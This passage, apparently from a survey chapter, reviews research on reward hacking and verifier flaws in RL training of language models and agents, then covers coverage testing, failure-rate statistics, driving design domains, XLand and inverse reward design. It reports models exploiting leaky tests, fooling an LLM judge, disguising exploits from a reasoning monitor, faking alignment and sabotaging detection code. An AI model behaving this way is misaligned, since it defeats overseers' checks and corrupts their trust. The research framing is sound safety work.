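In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested the effect of naturally occurring errors, choosing the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short programming tasks from a public benchmark. The reward came from the benchmark's own tests (about three per task) in one condition and from a separate set of about 105 tests per task in the other. The two conditions were otherwise the same, and each had five runs of 400 steps.

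Roughly 15% of the programs rewarded under the original tests failed the larger set, and an audit of all 2,821 such cases found that about 48% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the larger set or similar artifacts. Still, the two conditions ended only 0.20 percentage points apart on held-out tasks, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75, within the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. The share of false positives was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes rather than taught the model to exploit the tests.

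Two other small models gave broadly similar results. Zhang also ran both for 800 steps, and the false positives' share of the reward still did not grow, although for one model the test could have missed a moderate rise.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that training on logic puzzles produced shortcuts. The model sees descriptions of trains and has to write a rule that explains which ones go east, for example those with a red car. A verifier that only checks whether the answer labels these trains correctly will also accept a list of the eastbound trains. The researchers trained two copies of a model, changing only the verifier. One verifier checked the labels, and the other checked the answer on a copy of the puzzle with the trains renamed, where a real rule still works but a list of names fails. With the first verifier, a gap between the scores on original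 and renamed puzzles opened midway through training and kept widening, while with the second it stayed near zero. The renamed puzzle is in effect a distinguishing level, and the second verifier tests every answer on one.

Helff and colleagues also tested finished models and counted 40 shortcuts in the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The tested models that had not trained with verifiable rewards took none, but they differ from the others in many ways, so the controlled training experiment is better evidence about the cause. All of these results come from one family of puzzles.

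The two studies differ in model, training length and task, so it is uncertain why only one found growing exploitation. A plausible reason is that a single trick worked on every logic puzzle in one study, while the wrong programs in the other had little in common. On the programming task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs that the audit confirmed as wrong were different from one another. If so, 300 verifiers with unrelated mistakes are less dangerous than 300 that share the same mistake. Generated environments would then be at particular risk, because a single model may write thousands of verifiers and repeat the same oversight. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which another team injected systematic errors into the verifier, with results that ranged from a plateau in performance to a collapse.

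### What else a model learns when it cheats

Both studies measured performance on tasks similar to the training tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined behavior in situations much less similar to training. Reward hacking means earning the reward by exploiting the verifier instead of doing the task. They first gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack rewards, through synthetic documents or a prompt. They then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because the verifiers were exploitable.

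The model learned to exploit the verifiers, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that no verifier had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users, and in 12% of trials tried to sabotage code for research on detecting reward hacking. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

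The researchers then kept the same tools and verifiers but added a line to the training prompt saying that exploiting the verifier was acceptable in this setting, a method they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still exploited the verifiers almost all the time, but misaligned behavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that a model that cheats against its developers' apparent wishes learns to act like something that defies them, whereas a model that cheats with permission is following instructions. The prompt is therefore part of the goal specification, even when it does not affect which solutions earn a reward.

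The study shows that this kind of generalization can happen, but not how often in normal training, because the researchers chose exploitable environments and told the model about exploits beforehand. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the programming experiment looked like honest mistakes rather than cheating. The number of false positives may therefore be a poor guide to this risk. A model that buys the blue mug by mistake and one that tampers with the order records both get an undeserved reward, but the second may be more likely to treat its action as cheating.

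### Planting shortcuts and hardening verifiers

Developers can measure how readily a model cheats by planting shortcuts whose use software can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) added a simulated file system to a collection of text games. Depending on the game, the file system contained the solution, a bug in the rules, or access to the opponent's instructions. Across 12 models, the exploitation rate averaged 17.2% and ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments with fewer models, models generally cheated more in harder games, and explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. In a series of games with a shared memory, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

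These environments measure cheating but don't remove it. The software counts any reading of the hidden solution as cheating, even if the agent was only exploring. A model that ignores planted shortcuts might still exploit an accidental one.

Accidental ones are common. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the verifiers' code. The models found exploits in 22% of the tasks, so the 3% in the example looks too low. This audit suggests that benchmark authors often don't get correctness right, although Li and colleagues describe its evaluation as well established, unlike that of diversity, complexity and realism.

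Zeng and colleagues repair verifiers automatically. They first move the verifier into a separate sandbox, so that it receives only the agent's output files. One model then searches for an exploit with the verifier's code in view, and another proposes a patch. The software accepts the patch if a review finds that the task hasn't changed, known good solutions still pass, and a model with no hints can still solve the task. Then the search starts again. The models doing the repairs were weaker than those used to test the result. These are the success rates of Claude Opus 5 per attempt on 102 tasks:

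| Environment | Honest attempts | Cheating without hints | Cheating with the verifier's code in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After repeated repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs hardly affected honest work, but an attacker who could read the code still succeeded in most attempts. An agent in training doesn't normally see that code, but it gets thousands of attempts and a reward whenever one works. Its eventual success rate could therefore be well above the 12.1% for an attacker without hints.

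### Repairing verifiers during training

Some exploits appear only once the agent is good enough to find them. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, therefore patch verifiers during training. A detector runs the submitted code and looks for signs of an exploit. The suspicious attempt keeps its reward, so the agent gains nothing by disguising it. A separate model then writes a patch, which takes effect only if the task is unchanged, the exploit fails and known good solutions pass. These checks also protect against false alarms, because a patch that blocks a correct solution will usually block the known good solutions too, and the software will reject it.

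The researchers compared this with other responses. The last column shows the share of 120 held-out tasks on which at least one of eight attempts was actually correct.

| Response to a suspected exploit | Exploits during training | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Penalize what a monitor flags in the reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
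| Penalize what the detector finds | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Leave the attempt out of the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the verifier and similar ones | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Removing tasks left only 5 of the original 256 by step 55. The monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught less than 1% of exploits after step 67, because the agent had learned to disguise them. Removing tasks didn't help even though it relied on the same detector as the last three responses in the table, so reliable detection is not enough by itself. When the tasks stayed in training, penalties based on that detector raised the share of solved tasks to 38.3%. Repair added another 8.4 points, a smaller but statistically significant gain.

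The experiment favored the method in some ways. The agent was a model with 4 billion parameters that the researchers had first trained on 3,000 examples of cheating, and the 256 training tasks contained eight known families of weakness. A larger model that invents its own exploits might get past the detector.

### How an agent fooled the judge in Gaia2

Verifiers that include a language model can fail in other ways. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, tests agents on tasks in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps. Its verifier, part of the Agents Research Environments (ARE) platform, checks every action that changes something against a reference solution (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026, *Gaia2*). Exact values, such as an email's identifier, must match. A language model judges whether free text, such as the email's body, means the same as the reference.

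When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit it in search tasks, where the only action that counts is the final message to the user. The agent filled its messages with increasingly complicated code-like text that contained no answer, and the judge accepted them. The researchers added a message-style check to every task and report that this stopped the exploit in later experiments.

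The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A language model that judged whole runs by itself agreed on 72%, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. This is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' environments, where a language model makes the final decision. They chose a language model because rigid checks give wrong results when the environment malfunctions. Their judge also sees the results of code-based checks, so it may well do better than 53%.

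Even the 99% may not hold in training. The 450 runs came from various models attempting the benchmark. An agent that trains against the verifier gets a reward for every wrong answer the verifier accepts, so it can learn to produce such answers far more often than those models did.

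## Judging whether the distribution covers deployment

Gaia2's verifier was 99% reliable on one mix of runs and could be much less reliable on another. Agents' test scores have the same limitation, because each is an average over some distribution of levels.

To argue that a maze-running mouse is ready for deployment, its designer would have to show that $\Lambda$ can produce mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and that it produces them often enough to affect learning. One such maze in 10,000 is probably too few if the training distribution is fixed. The designer would also have to test the mouse on some mazes from outside the training generator, because all the generator's mazes share the same false cues.

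### Testing inside and outside the training range

The available tests depend on how much control the experimenter has over the levels. Kirk and colleagues point out that when the experimenter controls only a random seed, as in Procgen, the only real choice is how many seeds to train on. If training uses nearly all the seeds, testing on the rest checks little more than whether the agent has memorized its training levels. They still consider testing on held-out seeds a better default for reinforcement learning than testing on the training levels.

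In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues measured memorization in CoinRun by training agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and testing them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Agents that got a new level in every episode, about 2 million in total, did best. A larger network did better on new levels at every training-set size, so 4,000 is not a general requirement. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes overfitting as the typical result of training on a limited number of environments, even if they come from the test distribution.

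An experimenter who can set individual properties can run more informative tests. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, some training levels have friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the others have gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1.

| Test | Friction | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation: within the training settings | 0.5 | 1 |
| Combinatorial interpolation: familiar values in a new combination | 0.5 | 0.5 |
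| Extrapolation: at least one value outside its training range | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The middle test can be harder than it sounds. A sliding box travels a distance proportional to 1/(friction × gravity) before it stops. Friction × gravity is never below 0.5 in training but is 0.25 in the middle test, so the box slides at least twice as far as in any training level with the same starting speed. A designer should therefore also check the range of quantities that depend on several settings.

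Extrapolation is harder still, especially to categories absent from training, such as a new type of object. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard agent to handle entirely unfamiliar values correctly without prior knowledge or some way to adapt. Some experiments combine the tests. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) includes a ball-in-cup task where either gravity or string length is outside its training range and the other is inside.

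Researchers often report the difference between training and test scores, but this difference is also about zero for a policy that acts at random or an agent that follows a false cue shared by the training and test levels. In a 2018 study that Cobbe and colleagues cite, Justesen and colleagues found that an agent's score on human-designed levels can depend strongly on which generators produced its training levels.

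### What 300 runs without a failure prove

If an agent fails on a share $p$ of levels, it passes $n$ independently drawn levels with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is 4.9%. If an agent passes all 300, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1%. This bound is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 levels without a failure.

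The samples have to be independent. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses a common protocol in which the agent plays 10 episodes in each of 20 settings. If an agent succeeded in all 200 episodes, the 95% upper bound on the share of settings it can't handle would be about 14% ($1 - 0.05^{1/20}$), because the test has only 20 independent samples, one per setting.

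Testing many policies also weakens the result. Suppose a team tests 20 policies, each with a failure rate of 1%. The chance that at least one passes 300 levels without a failure is $1 - (1-0.049)^{20} \approx 63\%$. If the team then presents only that policy's perfect record, the 95% confidence is unwarranted.

Even a carefully designed test bounds an agent's failure rate only on the distribution that the testers sampled. A situation with probability 0.001 in that distribution is missing from 1,000 draws about 37% of the time ($0.999^{1000}$) and from 300 draws about 74% of the time. An agent that always fails in this situation and nowhere else will therefore usually pass the 300-level test. If the situation makes up 10% of deployment, the agent's failure rate in deployment is 10%.

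By the same arithmetic, the situation is missing from 82% of training sets of 200 levels, the usual number in Procgen, but from only 2% of sets of 4,000 levels.

To carry a test result over to deployment, let $f(\theta)$ be the probability that the agent fails on level $\theta$, and let $k$ be the largest ratio between a level's probability in deployment and its probability in the test. Then

$$\sum_\theta P_{\text{deploy}}(\theta)\, f(\theta) \;\le\; k \sum_\theta P_{\text{test}}(\theta)\, f(\theta).$$

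In this example $k$ is at least 100, so a 1% bound in the test becomes a 100% bound in deployment, which is useless. If some deployment level has probability zero in the test, no finite $k$ exists.

With $k = 100$, showing that the failure rate in deployment is at most 1% would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Testing the rare situation separately takes far fewer runs. If the agent passes 366 levels with the situation and 366 without it, the tester can be 95% confident that both failure rates are at most 1%, which means the rate for any mixture of the two is also at most 1%. But someone must first think of the situation, and the levels within each group must still resemble those in deployment.

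### Searching real recordings for a program's scenes

Labeled recordings can show which situations occur in deployment. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that searches such recordings for scenes that match a Scenic program, in order to check whether failures found by falsification in a simulator also happen with real images. A scene matches if the program could generate it with nonzero probability, or nonzero density for continuous values. A scene can match even if it contains extra objects, and the algorithm compares only the features that appear in both the program and the labels.

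The algorithm translates the program into constraints, which a solver checks against the label step by step. For example, the solver checks whether the ego's recorded position is on the road, then whether its heading is possible there. The algorithm must also match the recorded cars to the cars in the program, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of road users.

The researchers tried this on 700 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, after leaving out images with more than four objects. Three people searched the same images by hand.

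| Scenario | Images that all three people chose | Images that the algorithm chose |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Ego driving against the traffic | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the three people had agreed on, plus 20 others. Twelve of these were real matches, and the other eight were wrong because of bad labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in the intersection when the image showed them on the sidewalk. Each search took between 7 and 40 minutes, while a person needed about an hour for all five searches, so the algorithm saved labor but not time on this small dataset.

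None of the 700 images contained a cut-in, so the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the share of cut-ins among the images that remained after filtering. Cut-ins may be more common in the crowded scenes that the researchers left out.

A match shows that the program can produce the scene, but not how often it does. A program for "a car on the road" would match almost every scene with a car in it. A reviewer can also take a random sample of real scenes and count how many don't match any training program. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two similar measures by De Gelder and colleagues. One is the share of the intended driving conditions that the recordings cover, and the other is the share of the recorded driving that the scenario catalog covers.

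Both kinds of search can check only what the labels record. The nuScenes labels in this experiment contained only each object's position, heading and type, so the searches could not show whether the training programs lacked rain. The searches also covered only still scenes. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) extends the definition of a match to video by comparing the road users' recorded actions with the behaviors in the program.

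### Choosing a policy with 64 real images

Roboticists often train many policies with different randomization ranges and then have to pick one. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) trained 60 policies to lift a small cube with a robot arm, using 20 ways of randomizing the camera images. Testing each one took 60 to 75 minutes, so they looked for a way to rank the policies without running them on the robot.

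If a policy's training images cover reality, real images should produce familiar patterns of activity in its network. For each policy, the researchers fitted a probability model to the activity in one layer during training, then measured how probable the activity produced by real images was under this model. They also measured the policy's performance in simulated settings held out of training. They rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them, so a policy had to do well on both to rank highly.

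To check the rankings, they ran every policy on 49 real grasps, and success rates ranged from 0% to 92%. They compared 225 versions of the method, which differed in the layer, the probability model, the simulated test and the measure of performance. The combined score ranked the policies more accurately than the simulation score alone in 87% of versions, and more accurately than the image score alone in 86%. Images of 64 starting positions worked about as well as 704 images from complete grasps.

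Adding the real images improved the ranking's correlation with real performance by 53% on average when the simulated test had no randomization, but by only 5% when it was heavily randomized. Making the simulated test harder through randomization was therefore nearly as useful as adding real images.

The experiment covered one task and tested only visual differences, and still images contain little information about friction. A high rank also doesn't mean a policy is good enough to deploy or has learned the right goal. If the CoinRun agent's network doesn't represent the coin, an image with the coin in a new place may produce ordinary activity.

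### ScenicProver's guarantees

Falsification finds failures but doesn't bound how often they happen. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that computes such a bound from tests, proofs and stated assumptions. A Scenic program defines the environment distribution. The engineer divides the system into components and writes a *contract* for each, stating what the component guarantees and under which assumptions.

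One case study is an emergency braking system that uses the median of three sensors' estimates of the distance to the car ahead. The researchers assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The researchers proved formally that when both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera's reading, because at least two of the three readings are accurate. These conditions make up 35% of the program's distribution and need no simulation, so all the testing time can go to the other 65%.

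The tool then combines the evidence. Suppose tests show that the distance estimate is accurate in at least 90% of the remaining scenes. Over the whole distribution, it is then accurate with a probability of at least

$$0.35 \times 1 + 0.65 \times 0.90 = 0.935.$$

The researchers also assume that the brakes slow the car as specified at least 99% of the time. The two possible failure rates, 6.5% and 1%, add up to 7.5%, which leaves a guarantee of 92.5% for the system. The method assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so their confidence levels multiply, and two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined confidence of 99.8%.

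In the study, eight hours of simulation showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Without the sensor guarantees, the same testing time gave a lower bound of 91.55%. For a simulated drone flying along a wall in the wind, the lower bounds were 99.81% with the guarantees and 99.61% without them, at 99.9% confidence.

The braking result demonstrates the method but is not evidence that the car is safe, since it allows failures in more than one case in 20. The simulated sensors added errors to the true distance, and the "camera" contained no neural network. Vin and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

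The guarantee also depends on the probabilities in the Scenic program. If the sensors' rated conditions made up only 10% of deployment instead of 35%, the calculation above would give $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.90 - 0.01 = 90\%$ instead of 92.5%. This correction is easy to make because the method keeps the two groups of conditions separate.

### The operational design domain

For road vehicles, engineers judge coverage against a written statement of operating conditions, the *operational design domain*. The British Standards Institution's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (BSI, 2023) defines this as the conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function, including limits on weather, place, time of day and traffic. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, specifies a taxonomy and a format for writing these conditions down, and BSI (2025) provides guidance on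 applying it.

Guidance from the University of York requires evidence that the vehicle operates safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. If developers can't show that the vehicle is safe enough, they may have to restrict the conditions further. They could exclude snow, for example, but they would then have to test what the vehicle does when snow starts to fall.

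No test can include every possible driving situation, so *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. A common approach is to divide each condition into bins and count how many bins the tests reach. *WM-Cov* (2026) also counts pairs of bins, because driving failures often come from a combination of circumstances and behavior. With four kinds of weather, five kinds of road and three times of day, five test runs can reach all 12 bins but at most 15 of the 47 pairs. It is less clear how much coverage is enough, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage.

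A list of operating conditions doesn't include their probabilities, so tests can reach every bin even if the training distribution almost never produces conditions in some of them. The list may also leave out the goal, as a list for CoinRun would if it contained only terrain, enemies and difficulty.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer with access to the level generator, the test results and a description of deployment can check the following points:

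1. The description includes where the goal can be and how long the task can last, as well as conditions such as weather and terrain.
2. Every condition in the description appears in levels sampled from the generator, not just in its code.
3. Each important condition has a similar probability in testing and deployment, or has its own set of tests.
4. The training set contains many different levels with each important condition. The expected number is the size of the set times the condition's probability.
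5. Conditions that can occur together in deployment also occur together in training, and derived quantities such as stopping distances cover their real range.
6. Some test levels come from recordings or from a person who didn't write the generator, and some are distinguishing levels for the proxy goals that the cue audit suggested.
7. The developers set the number of test runs in advance, drew new levels after each retraining, and based their bounds on the number of independent levels rather than episodes.
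8. In a random sample of real situations, nearly all match some training program, and the developers have examined those that don't.
9. Every guarantee comes with a list of its assumptions and the evidence for each.
10. The system detects when it has left the described conditions, and the developers have tested what it does next.

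## Whether broader training can replace a precise reward

Most of that checklist is about the levels and treats the reward as given. A more ambitious idea is that varied enough levels could make up for a crude reward.

The argument for broader training is that each new kind of level can rule out proxy goals without the designer having to name them. Suppose that 1,000 proxy goals fit the first set of levels, and that on each new kind of level, half of the remaining proxies earn noticeably less than the intended goal. After ten new kinds of level, only about one proxy is left ($1000/2^{10} \approx 1$). A simple reward of 1 for reaching the cheese is then enough if the cheese can be anywhere, in any kind of maze, next to any kind of object.

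### XLand's worlds and games

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents on a very wide range of tasks at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their environment, XLand, is a simulated 3D playground. Each task has three parts:

- The *world* is a landscape of tiles, ramps and platforms, with movable objects in three colors and four shapes. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three.
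- The *game* gives every player a goal.
- The *co-players* are the policies that control the other players.

Goals are short logical formulas. They use relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold" between players, objects and floors, and the negations of these relations. A formula lists one or more options, and each option lists conditions that must all hold at once, for example "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow one, or see the opponent". Let $\phi_{ij}(s)$ be 1 if condition $j$ of option $i$ holds in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

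$$r(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s).$$

The minimum over an option's conditions is 1 only if they all hold, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option is complete. The player receives this maximum as its reward at each of 900 time steps, or two minutes of play. The agent sees its own formula, but not its reward or the other players' goals.

With about 200 relations and three options of three conditions each, the language can express more than $10^{18}$ goals and $10^{37}$ two-player games. A world of 9 by 9 tiles can have more than $10^{16}$ layouts.

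Many of these tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. The training software therefore tested the agent and a random-action control policy ten times each on every proposed task. It kept a task only if the control policy did badly and the agent usually beat it by a set margin but rarely scored high. In an experiment that had already removed two other components, removing this selection cut performance by about 65%.

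The plain reward was not enough to get learning started. For the first two of five generations of agents, Stooke and colleagues used a different reward, given to an agent for alternately making its goal true and false. This encouraged the agents to interact with objects. Later generations started by imitating the best earlier agent and trained on the plain reward.

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of 11,746 held-out tasks. The remaining tasks were impossible even for a person, such as making an opponent pick something up. On 42 hand-written tasks, which included hide and seek and capture the flag, it averaged 585 points out of a maximum of 900. After 30 more minutes of training on each of several hand-written tasks, its average score on them rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while agents that started from scratch reached 9%.

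These results are strong evidence that varied training produces general skills, but weaker evidence about crude rewards, because XLand's reward is exact, though simple. The software has access to every object's position and checks the formula at each step.

An agent could exploit a reward formula that left out part of what the task's name suggested. In the task *Stop Rolling*, a sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is neither on the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, collecting reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body. It could often pin the sphere against a wall and earn reward for the rest of the episode. Further training led to the better behavior in this task because that behavior also earned more under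 the formula.

Another hand-written task put a chasm between the agent and its target. Agents fell in and got stuck. Despite the enormous range of layouts in training, no world had a place that an agent couldn't leave, so agents had never had a reason to avoid one.

### The Adaptive Agent and generated worlds

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team at DeepMind, 2023) extended XLand with *production rules*, which vary what objects do. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. A task can hide some of its rules, so the agent has to experiment. It plays each task for several trials of 10 to 40 seconds and remembers the earlier ones, so it can discover which objects combine in one trial and combine them faster in the next.

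The extended space has more than $10^{40}$ tasks. The team's Adaptive Agent, AdA, trained on a pool of 25 billion of them. It used a version of prioritized level replay, which did much better than uniform sampling. A pool of this size led to higher test scores than one of 200 million, especially for larger networks and on the tasks where agents scored lowest.

On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA improved from trial to trial about as fast as human players. People could solve a small set of tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another. Situations that require this are extremely rare in XLand.

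Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA receives its previous reward as an input, so it may learn to use the reward to correct itself during a new task. If so, AdA depends on a correct reward in deployment as well as in training.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent built on Google's language model Gemini. It plays 3D video games with a simulated keyboard and mouse, and learned mostly from recordings of human players. It also practiced in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds from text descriptions or images. During practice, one model sets the tasks and another supplies the reward.

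Genie 3 can supply any number of worlds, but it doesn't provide an exact reward like XLand's. A generated video has no table of object positions to check a formula against, so a model has to judge whether the agent succeeded. If that model makes a systematic mistake, the same mistake will probably recur in thousands of worlds.

### Levels that eliminate nothing

The counting argument relied on the assumption that each new kind of level eliminates half of the remaining proxies. A level can eliminate a proxy only if the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior on that level and the reward favors the intended behavior. If a proxy passes each new kind of level with probability $m$, it passes $n$ independent kinds with probability $m^n$, which is about 0.1% for $m = 0.5$ and $n = 10$, but 100% for any $n$ if $m = 1$.

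In CoinRun, "go right" was a proxy of this second type. Training on 100 million levels failed to eliminate it because the coin was always in the same place, but moving the coin in 2% of the levels in a much smaller set helped a lot.

### A cleaning robot in ten houses and in a thousand

When the reward is wrong in the same way on every level, broader training reinforces the mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that throws out its dust so it can collect more.

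Suppose the designer wants clean floors and gives the robot 1 point per gram of dust collected. Each house has 100 grams of dust, which the robot takes the first of its two hours to collect. The robot can also empty its bag onto the floor. Picking the dust up again takes 10 minutes on tiles and an hour on carpet.

A robot that cleans once and then stops gets 100 points, and the floors stay clean for the second hour. If it instead spends the second hour emptying its bag onto the tiles and vacuuming up the dust six times, it gets 700 points, but there is dust on the floor for almost the whole two hours.

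If the robot trains in ten houses that all have tiles next to the charger, it may learn to empty its bag next to the charger. In a new house with carpet there, it can pick up the dust only once in the second hour, so it gets 200 points.

If the robot trains in a thousand houses with the tiles in different places, the charger is no longer a reliable cue, so the robot has to learn to look for tiles. It then gets 700 points in almost any new house. Broader training has removed a false cue, as it would in the mazes, but it has also made the robot exploit its reward more reliably.

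These houses, like the tasks with faulty verifiers, are distinguishing levels whose reward favors the wrong goal, so adding more of them would not help. Under this reward, a robot that cleans once and stops has a regret of 600 points in every house, so regret-based training would also push it toward emptying its bag.

Adding houses can also introduce an exploit that was missing before. If one house in 50 has a floor that makes the trick worthwhile, a set of ten houses has an 82% chance of containing none ($0.98^{10}$), while a set of a thousand contains about 20. A designer can discover the flaw by watching the robot in those houses, but not by reading only the average score, which shows an improvement.

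Broader training does help with reward errors that vary at random. Suppose the dust meter reads too high in some kitchens and too low in others, with a standard deviation of 20%, and the robot can't tell which is which. Across ten houses, the average error is typically about 6% ($20/\sqrt{10}$), so the robot might learn to favor or neglect kitchens. Across a thousand houses, the average error is about 0.6%.

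### Deciding what counts as clean

Training a robot vacuum in a thousand houses instead of ten also exposes it to more things it should leave alone, such as a half-finished jigsaw puzzle, a child's beads or a tray of sand for a pet tortoise. If the reward measures whatever enters the vacuum's bag, the robot earns points for picking up all of them. Adding a penalty for picking up beads would solve the problem only for beads. Rewarding the robot for leaving the floor as the owner wants it would cover every case, but someone would have to find out what the owner wants in each one.

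XLand needs no such judgments, because a sphere either touches the red floor or it doesn't. Designers of household robots could use a language model to make them, but they would then need to make sure it judges correctly in all those houses.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a formal model in which the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimizes an approximation.

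### Working out a reward from behavior

People can also show what they want. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer watches an agent act optimally and infers its reward. Many rewards usually fit the same behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two causes of this ambiguity.

Some rewards are only different notations for the same preferences. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can tell these apart, and none needs to. (An agent that is indifferent between all states could also behave in any way at all, so no behavior rules out indifference.)

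Other ambiguities come from the environment. If an agent always walks to square x, it may value only x, or it may also value square y a little. The observer can test this by moving the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent now goes to y, it must value y too, and the observer can estimate how much from the distances.

Amin and Singh prove that a few environments are enough if the observer can set the transition rules freely:

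1. To find the state with the highest reward, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent choose in each pair whether to stay or switch. A single environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round eliminates half of the candidates.
2. A similar knockout finds the state with the lowest reward.
3. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $q$ and to the best state otherwise. After each choice, the observer halves the range of values for $q$ at which the agent could be indifferent. That value gives the state's reward.

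With 100 states, each of the two knockouts takes 7 rounds, and another 7 rounds of gambles locate every reward to within 1% of the range between the worst and best, for a total of 21 environments. In general, the number of environments grows with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and an error of $\varepsilon$.

For an observer who can only build walls, and so has less control, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards. This rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as many rewards. They also show that a single environment reveals little. In a 10 by 10 grid with rewards of 0, 1 and 10, they tried 100 single mazes with various settings, and even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on some square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017)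 also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, with the aim of generalizing to new tasks.

The theorem supports part of the case for broader training, because 21 well-chosen environments can reveal more about a goal than ten million mazes that all have the cheese in the corner. But the theorem is about an observer learning from an agent, whereas in training the agent learns from a reward.

Engineers could use the method to test a trained agent, but the agent may not act optimally for any single reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the wall to which its own critic assigned a high value. Engineers could also use the method to learn a reward from a person, but the person would have to act well in every environment, so a human would still supply the information about what is right. For the cleaning robot, the method could measure precisely how much the robot values collecting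 dust, but engineers would still have to correct the reward.

### Reading the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *inverse reward design* uses the written reward itself as evidence. Alice, the engineer in their example, wrote a reward for a robot on maps with grass and dirt, and the robot later met lava. Their method assumes that she probably chose a reward that leads to good behavior on the maps she had in mind:

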